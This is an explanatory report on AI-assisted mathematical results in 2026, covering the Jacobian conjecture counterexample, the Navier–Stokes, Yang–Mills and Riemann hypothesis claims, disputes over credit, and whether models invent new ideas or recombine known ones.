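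The most important reuse came from people, about a week after the announcement. In 1974 Erdős had conjectured that for a large set of *n* numbers, the number of different pairwise sums or the number of different pairwise products must be close to *n*². The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, using number fields of rising degree. Schildkraut (2026), one of the four, told an audience at Stanford that OpenAI's disproof had inspired the construction.

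*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) uses a smaller example to explain the trick that both disproofs share. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 pairwise sums and 25 pairwise differences. Lists of *d* members of the set, added and subtracted entry by entry, have 26^*d* sums and 25^*d* differences, so this small, accidental advantage becomes as large as one likes as *d* grows. For unit distances and for sums and products, the difficult step is bringing the high-dimensional example back to the plane or the line without losing the advantage, which number fields make possible.

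AI systems have also built on the method. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (July 2026) reports that an agent running on a public model disproved the same conjecture, though the human disproof had already appeared. For *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), the author chose the general method, planning to use high-degree number fields to improve a known exponent to 4/5. By the author's account, GPT-5.6 Pro supplied the "decisive new idea", a different lattice, which brought the exponent to the best possible value of 2/3.

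### Polynomial maps that can be undone

A *polynomial map* takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). If the outputs are *u* and *v*, then *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*², so the inverse, which recovers the inputs from the outputs, is also a polynomial map.

The *Jacobian determinant* measures how a map stretches small regions near each point. In the example, the first output changes at a rate of 1 as *x* changes and 2*y* as *y* changes. The rates for the second output are 0 and 1, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 everywhere. For the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*), the determinant is 2*x*, which is zero along the line *x* = 0. This map folds the plane along that line, so (1, *y*) and (−1, *y*) land on the same point.

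Wherever the determinant is not zero, one can undo the map locally, meaning that nearby points have different images. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map of complex numbers whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, so that if one can undo the map near every point, one can undo the whole map. The one-variable case is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to a New Scientist report that appears on Human Progress as *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*.

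To refute it, one needs a polynomial map, a check that its determinant is a nonzero constant, and two different points with the same image. On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted such a map on X. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

*p* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*r* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) records that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points A = (0, 0, −1/4), B = (1, −3/2, 13/2) and C = (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). This is immediate for A. For B, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. Then *p* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, *q* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and *r* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The calculation for C is almost the same.

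A reader can therefore check the collision by hand, and compute the determinant with a page of algebra or in a moment by computer. By the following day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had verified the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. The result was never in doubt the way a long AI-written proof can be.

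### Why the map works

It is less obvious how a map can be reversible near every point and still send three points to one. Some algebra gives the answer. For a point with *x* ≠ 0, let *s* = *y* + 1/*x*. Substituting the formulas above shows that

*rs*³ − 2*s*² + *qs* − 2*p* = 0 and *x* = 2/(3*rs*² − 4*s* + *q*)

So anyone who knows the image (*p*, *q*, *r*) can look for the original point by solving a cubic equation for *s*. A cubic can have three different roots, and each leads to a different point. For the image (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation reduces to *s*² = 1/4. The root *s* = −1/2 gives *x* = 1, the point B, and *s* = 1/2 gives *x* = −1, the point C. The point A has *x* = 0 and needs separate treatment.

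A map like this would normally fold where two roots merge, and its determinant would be zero there. But the denominator of *x* is the slope of the cubic at *s*, which is zero exactly when *s* is a repeated root. As two roots approach each other, *x* goes to infinity, so no point of the original space reaches the fold.

Speyer published a geometric explanation four days after the announcement. For a fixed *r*, each value of *s* gives a straight line in the plane of *p* and *q*, and all these lines are tangent to one curve. Three of these tangents pass through a typical point of the plane, so the map sends three different points to it. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extends this idea to every dimension above two and to maps that send arbitrarily many points to one. A November paper, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets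 of Keller maps* (2026), still lists the two-variable case as open.

Counterexamples to two related statements, the Gaussian Moments and Hessian conjectures, followed soon afterwards. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites July preprints that contain them.

### How Fable found it

Very little is public about how the discovery was made. In the post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, Alpöge thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and "my other close friend fable" for working during the World Cup final. The post doesn't include the prompts, the number of attempts or any description of Alpöge's own contribution. He is a research mathematician, and a good hint from him could have supplied most of the idea, so the result can't count as autonomous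 on this evidence.

Nobody could have found this map by blind search. Polynomials of the same degrees in three variables have up to 239 coefficients between them, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹¹³ maps to try. But the map has a symmetry. Dividing *x* by a number λ while multiplying *y* by λ and *z* by λ² multiplies the three outputs by λ², λ and 1/λ. Someone who required that symmetry from the start would have only 20 coefficients to determine, which makes a search with computer algebra plausible. Fable may have worked that way, or from tangent lines, or from something else. How it found the map matters because the creative step in such a search would be deciding to look only at maps with this symmetry.

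### Known tools, or a choice no expert had made

In their signed comments, nine mathematicians give two readings of the unit-distance proof. Some stress that its ingredients already existed. Thomas Bloom calls the construction "a natural, albeit highly non-trivial, generalisation" of Erdős's own. To find it, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's stated belief in it, think other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory, a combination Bloom thinks was unlikely. Melanie Matchett Wood goes further, believing that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they did on reading the AI's proof.

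Gowers tries to measure this by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. The first hints would be to look for a counterexample and, in effect, to generalise the standard construction. Sawin suggested to him a more specific hint, which was to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers suspects the whole list would be fairly short, much shorter than for Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances. He had at first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture, which he expected to need a major new idea. Learning that it was a disproof "came as a big relief". Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, without hesitation.

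Other contributors to the companion paper put more weight on the choice that nobody had made. Noga Alon writes that the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Shankar thinks the paper shows that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman warns against the temptation to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact".

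Tsimerman has a particular reason to say so, because before the AI result he had briefly tried to build a counterexample himself, at a colleague's suggestion. He used a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

Sawin explains in his comment why this approach had seemed unable to improve on Erdős's bound. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to fix one number field and take larger and larger regions of it, but this gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one picks. An expert who did this calculation would see no sign that the choice of field matters, and so would have no reason to try an infinite sequence of fields.

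Tsimerman's attempt is better evidence than Wood's counterfactual. He had two of the hints on Gowers's list and knew the number theory, yet he stopped one step short. Wood made her estimate after seeing the answer. Her imagined meeting also starts with a decision to look for a counterexample, which was part of the model's contribution. But Tsimerman says his attempt was brief, and a longer one might have succeeded.

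The unit distance disproof was therefore non-routine by the definition used here. No specialist knew to make the decisive choice, and other mathematicians used it almost immediately. But the disproof introduced no new theory, and it was a short step from existing knowledge once somebody decided to take it. Bloom notes that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and that some people in the field may be disappointed to learn so little about geometry from the disproof.

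The evidence on the Jacobian conjecture is thinner because no comparable set of expert comments accompanied it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told New Scientist that it was "a pretty big deal" and probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. One reason to call the discovery routine is that the finished map uses only school algebra. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) even describes how one might have found it by elementary means. But van den Essen had published a book on the conjecture in 2000 and wrote this note only after a colleague sent him the counterexample. Specialists had had the tools for decades but had not decided to combine them in this way. That makes the discovery non-routine as well, although it is unclear how much of it was Fable's.

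In August OpenAI announced ten more advances at once. If Schneier's classification of the AI results up to that month holds for all ten, none of them introduced a new method.

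## Famous conjectures claimed from September to November 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman proved. Between 8 September and 20 November, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced results about three of the other six.

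A reader can check the Jacobian counterexample with a page of algebra, but these three proofs run to 166 pages, 1,147 pages, and 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians therefore rely mostly on software to check whether the theorems are true, and they have to rely on people with a stake in the answer to learn where the ideas came from.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

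∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = νΔ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid moving with velocity *u*. On the right, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, which evens out differences in speed. The pressure is *p*, and *f* is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller.

The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Under the official description, a proof of any one of four statements solves the problem. In statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth if there is no outside force, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats like a tiled floor (B). In statements C and D, a smooth outside force can make a smooth motion break down in the same two settings.

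OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite while its speed grows without limit. The result doesn't settle whether a fluid's speed can grow without limit when no outside force acts on it.

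Allowing a force might seem to make the problem easy. One could choose any motion that blows up and let *f* be whatever force balances the equation, but that force usually becomes infinite too. A much simpler equation, for a single number *x*, has the same difficulty:

*x*′ = *x*² − *x* + *f*

Here *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes, *x*² makes *x* grow faster as it gets larger, and −*x* acts as friction. The solution *x* = 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at time *t* = 1, but it needs the force *f* = 1/(1 − *t*), which also becomes infinite. If we add 1/2 to that solution, it needs only a constant force of 1/4, and *x* still becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, a correction like this has to work at every point in space at once. In OpenAI's description of its solution, the terms of the equation similarly become enormous near the vortex but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

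The overall strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they build an infinite sequence of smooth solutions, called layers, and combine them in a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Most specialists were using a different approach based on computer simulations. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

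### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, when staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open problems. Some groups of agents tried to prove statements A and B, and others tried to prove C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

Staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Nearly 100 agents found such a blow-up in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to other groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had a Navier–Stokes proof.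 GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates $6 million to $10 million for the Navier–Stokes work. The $15 million total is a better guide to the cost of such a result because it includes the problems on which OpenAI announced nothing at the time.

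According to OpenAI, people chose the problem, suggested starting with an easier version, the Euler equations, and decided which findings to pass on, while the agents supplied the mathematics. That nearly meets this report's definition of autonomous. The suggestion was a mathematical hint, although anyone who works on fluids would know it. The rumour also helped, because it gave OpenAI's staff a reason to think that a solution was within reach, which mathematicians working on an open problem usually don't have.

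### The dispute over credit

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July. Alpöge worked at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster in a personal capacity. They had spent most of a year trying to extend the Madrid approach using several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They announced it on the night of 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

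Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned about his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more than they admitted, and that "they" might mean the agents rather than a person. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

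OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. But the magazine found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had used.

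In a separate dispute about authorship, Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the pair's unpublished work influenced the model. The similar methods are weak evidence that it did, because both groups could read what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. Even if OpenAI is right on every point, the cascade was a human idea. The dispute is about the origin of the missing step, which makes the force smooth.

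### Two different Navier–Stokes proofs

Specialists soon accepted the theorem because the Lean code compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in September that the community seemed to agree it was correct. But hardly anyone could follow the 166-page paper, and the Lean proof does not show that the paper's argument is correct, because it uses a different one.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, first use a school-level example to show how such a mismatch can arise. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, based on the wrong factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a Lean proof that used the right factorisation, so the Lean proof is valid even though the written proof is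 wrong.

They then compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds a certain function and its first *m* derivatives. The bound depends on *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so the code proves a weaker statement. Both proofs sum one term for every point *k* of a two-dimensional grid, but the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³ in the paper and like 1/|*k*|⁴ in the Lean proof.

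The paper's stronger version looks sound. The number of grid points at a distance of about *r* from the centre grows in proportion to *r*, so together they contribute about *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*² to the sum. Adding 1/*r*² over all distances gives a finite total, as the lemma requires. The Lean proof uses a more wasteful argument to prove a weaker result, which is sufficient there.

The paper and the code also use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure far from the vortex, and Bastounis and colleagues found the resulting formulas hard to compare. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work at Cambridge, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

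A specialist who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper therefore has to check it herself or find a matching theorem in the code. Formal acceptance will also take time. The mathematician Yang-Hui He expects a committee's check to take more than a year, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Yang-Hui He (2026) reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* general agreement that they range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. OpenAI had not checked all the papers or formalized all of them in Lean. Roberts notes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some were later corrected or withdrawn.

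The most admired result was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. The places where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a large number *x*. If no zero has a real part greater than some number σ, the estimate is off by at most about *x*^σ.

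The Riemann hypothesis implies that σ can be 1/2, which is the best possible value. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis usually means the weaker claim that some σ below 1 works. Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing higher up the complex plane, so they gave no such σ. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had proved the result would get "an instant Fields Medal".

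Unlike the count of 372, FrontierMath's collection of open problems includes failures. Yang-Hui He reports that as of September, AI systems and people using them had solved 10 of its 49 problems. They had solved 6 of the 22 that proposers and referees had graded in advance as "moderately interesting", 2 of the 18 graded "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". AI systems had solved five of the ten alone and five with people.

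He also argues that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, but that figure comes from FrontierMath's Tier 4, where every problem already had an answer. On the open problems, the success rate was about 20%. That rate may have risen since September, but it suggests that OpenAI's 372 problems probably came from a larger number of attempts.

The volume of the release caused problems even where the proofs were correct. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained about papers that were almost impossible for people to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, said the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

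### Kakeya sets, fast algorithms and Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first is about Kakeya sets, which contain a needle of length 1 pointing in every direction. A Kakeya set can have zero area in the plane or zero volume in space, but the Kakeya conjecture is that it must still have full dimension. Roughly, dimension measures how fast the number of boxes of width δ needed to cover a set grows as δ shrinks. The number grows like 1/δ² for a flat square and like 1/δ³ for a solid cube. According to the conjecture, a Kakeya set in *n*-dimensional space needs nearly as many boxes as a solid *n*-dimensional block.

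Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, and Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for that work. OpenAI's release of 6 October already included a claimed proof of the four-dimensional case, dated 24 September, and one of a related conjecture in three dimensions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The new paper claims a proof for every dimension. If these proofs are right, AI systems went from the four-dimensional case to the general one in about a month.

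The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the yes-or-no problems that SAT solvers work on, when each condition involves at most three variables. With *n* variables, trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Better algorithms reduce this to *c*^*n* for some smaller *c*. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can bring *c* below some limit greater than 1. If it is false, for any *c* above 1, such as 1.001, there is an algorithm that takes at most some fixed multiple of *c*^*n* steps. That multiple could be enormous, so the disproof wouldn't necessarily lead to faster solvers. But computer scientists have used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and they would have to revisit those arguments.

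OpenAI published its model's output for both results. At the end of October specialists were only starting to work out what they meant.

The third claim concerns the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, which makes accurate predictions but has no rigorous mathematical foundation. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that every particle in it has at least some minimum mass above zero. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory exists, and has said little else about the result.

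OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, but has given it to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who say they want to be convinced that it is correct before they publish it. Waiting avoids another large release of unchecked pages, but mathematicians outside the committee cannot check the claim, so at the end of October it had far less support than the Navier–Stokes theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

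On 20 November Alpöge said in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at the negative even integers. It implies that the standard formula for estimating the number of primes below *x* is off by at most √*x* log *x*/(8π) once *x* is above a few thousand. When *x* is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by 38,262. A proof guarantees that the limit also holds for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

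Alpöge published Lean code but no paper. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the code has about 175,000 files. Alpöge said a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable. He later apologised for the page count and said it was a joke.

He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov used it to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number *N* of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a root at every solution and made each root repeat at least *m* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting repeats, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For a given *d*, making the roots repeat more often lowers this limit.

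Calculus can show that a root repeats. The polynomial (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 2), for example, has a double root at *x* = 1, where its slope is also zero. But a whole number such as 12 has no slope, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. According to Alpöge's note, a chain of *theta lifts* supplies one. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one repetition of a root. The number of lifts is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof needs to limit, so a sum of size one trillion would need about a million lifts.

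Reports disagree about whose idea the chain was. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the chain, a step Alpöge expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he found the chain himself and Claude worked out how long it had to be. The difference matters because it determines whether Claude produced the missing concept or solved a very hard technical problem after a person had supplied the concept.

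Alpöge's note is a poor source for settling this. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense".

The evidence that the theorem is true is much better. On 21 November the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly certified both the statement and the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked the code on his own computer and had seen checks by at least three other mathematicians. The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version, which covers a family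 of functions similar to zeta, and many other theorems depend on that version.

In early December, International Business Times quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no person yet fully understands the proof. According to IBTimes Australia, the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass before the institute considers awarding the prize. If Alpöge publishes a paper in 2027, he can't win the prize before 2029.

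Two other claims appeared on 20 November. Liu lists a result on the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, the case that OpenAI had left open in September. International Business Times mentions a separate study that claims a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Correct, autonomous and new

These results can be correct without being autonomous or new in method.

| Claim | Correct? | Autonomous? | New in method? |
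|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (8 September) | Lean proof accepted; the paper differs from it | Nearly, on OpenAI's account, which Buckmaster disputes | Known strategy with a new step for the smooth force |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (6 October) | Follows from the November theorem, whether or not its own proof is right | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kakeya in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | Specialists had just started on the released proofs at the end of October | Unclear | Unclear |
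| Yang–Mills existence (26 October) | Nobody outside the committee can check | Unclear | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | Lean developers certified the classical version | No; Alpöge chose the approach | Probably, but nobody has explained it fully |

The quasi-Riemann result follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which puts σ at 1/2, so it was certainly true once the Lean developers had certified that theorem. The October proof may still contain a useful method, but only if the proof is correct, which the later theorem does not establish.

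For Navier–Stokes, the right specialists are clearly Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had used the cascade since at least 2023. They knew exactly what was missing but had not found a way to make the force smooth. The proof therefore needed something they didn't have, which makes it non-routine by the definition used here.

The step may have been fairly short, though. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had found smooth forces for the Euler equations a few weeks earlier. If the two groups worked independently, anyone who combined the Madrid papers with a strong enough model could probably have found the missing step, but if they did not, the agents contributed less than OpenAI says.

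The amount of work doesn't show how new the step was. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. That much work could produce a new idea, or a very long proof made of routine steps. The paper gives readers little help in telling which it produced. Gómez-Serrano asked about it, "What parts are routine?" OpenAI spent roughly a million times as much on this theorem as Astra cost per correct answer in First Proof's October round, so the result is also weak evidence of what a mathematician with an ordinary budget could get from such a system.

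The case for calling the Riemann proof non-routine is stronger. Mathematicians had known Stepanov's method since 1969 but had no counterpart to repeated roots for whole numbers. If the chain of theta lifts supplies one, it connects two subjects in a way that no specialist already knew. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and well-understood proof would complete a dictionary between areas of mathematics that had been only partly connected. It will not be clear whether this proof does so until somebody can explain it.

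Commercial interests can't make Lean accept a bad proof, but they can affect how people describe Claude's contribution to the new idea. Almost everything public about the collaboration comes from Alpöge's note, which he posted the day after his employer's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. The note includes a timeline, which he says Claude compiled, that runs from the "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. The full record of the sessions between those dates should show who first proposed the chain.

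## Whether the systems find new ideas or recombine old ones

The third premise of the trajectory argument is that no barrier separates routine from non-routine work. One objection is that AI systems succeed by knowing nearly everything and taking small steps from what they know. If so, they could solve every problem close to published mathematics and still be unable to invent a technique, and rising scores on solved problems would not reveal this limitation. Schneier and a co-author made this objection in August 2026, writing that current systems are very strong at recombining existing ideas but weak at building new theory. They also granted that choosing the right direction and recognising an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, and expect AI to manage the rest some day.

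### When knowledge replaces invention

The small steps in this objection are shallow generalisations. Because a model has wide knowledge, it can rely mostly on memory to answer some questions that would require a person to invent something.

A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is an example. Alice picks a rule for which pairs of cities to join by straight roads. The rule may depend only on the shapes of the triangles that a pair forms with each of the other cities. Bob then places infinitely many cities, more than one unit apart and with no three in a line. Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities and never cross.

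She can win by joining two cities whenever no other city lies inside or on the circle whose diameter is the road between them. If two such roads crossed, their four ends would form a quadrilateral with at least one angle of 90 degrees or more. The city at that corner would lie inside or on the circle for the road between its two neighbours, so she would not have built that road. Showing that the roads connect every city takes a further argument.

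A contestant has to invent this rule, but geometers already call the networks it produces Gabriel graphs and have proved many facts about them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes how xAI's Grok 4 Heavy used Gabriel graphs to get further on the problem than earlier models. Its proof still had a mistake, because one step is valid only for finitely many cities. Epoch, which xAI had paid to do the evaluation, attributed the progress to background knowledge rather than an ability to find new approaches.

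Background knowledge helps much less with a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top but remembers where the monster was. The snail needs three attempts to be sure of getting across, whereas trying the columns one by one could take 2,023.

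On the first attempt the snail walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. If the monster is not in an end column, the snail can next go down the column to the monster's left as far as the third row, step across to the square below the monster, and continue straight down, because that column has no other monster. The only square on this route that might hold a monster is the one in the third row to the left. If it does, the mirror-image route on the right is safe, since the third row has only one monster. A monster in an end column needs a different route, but three attempts are still enough.

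Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned and Epoch published in October 2025, reports ten attempts at this problem by Google's model. The model answered 3 in four attempts, but with completely wrong reasoning, and it never found a correct solution, although one was public before its training ended. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this failure on the snail problem doesn't show the limits of current models. It does show why a model's success on the Gabriel graph problem would be little evidence of how it would do on a problem with no literature to draw on.

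### The FrontierMath ratings

Epoch meant the FrontierMath benchmark to test creativity as well as knowledge. According to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, more than 60 mathematicians helped develop it. The problems were new and unpublished, and the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics was less than 1%. When the benchmark opened, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems.

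The problem writers also rated each problem in the first three tiers from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it required. Epoch AI compared these ratings with Deep Think's results. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as the rating rose, and 0 would mean there was no overall trend.

| What the authors rated | Correlation with Deep Think's success | p-value |
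|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precision | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

The model did somewhat worse on problems that needed more knowledge or more exact calculation, but the creativity rating made little difference, perhaps none. Measured by squared correlation, the knowledge rating was associated with about 5% of the variation in results, the precision rating with about 6%, and the creativity rating with under 1%. Epoch saw the same pattern in most models it had tested.

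Epoch interpreted this as consistent with the objection, even though a system that cannot invent should fail mainly on the creative problems. It described knowledge and creativity as "somewhat fungible", meaning that someone who knows more of the earlier work has less to invent. A problem's creativity rating reflects what its author had to invent, which a model may already have known. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on was nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

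Deep Think sometimes solved a problem without using the literature or finding a new idea. One sample problem depends on a formula published in 2020. In some attempts the model recalled the formula, once crediting it to the wrong paper. In others it worked out small cases and guessed the pattern, and it never derived the formula any other way. A benchmark that marks only final answers gives all these attempts full credit.

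The ratings can't settle the argument, though, because an inventive model would also show a weak correlation with creativity. Even the correlations for knowledge and precision are low, which Epoch attributes to the difficulty of standardising such ratings, and creativity is probably the hardest of the three to rate consistently. GPT-6 Astra has now solved nearly all of Tier 4, which is harder than the rated tiers, so there are probably too few failures left to compare with the ratings.

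### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

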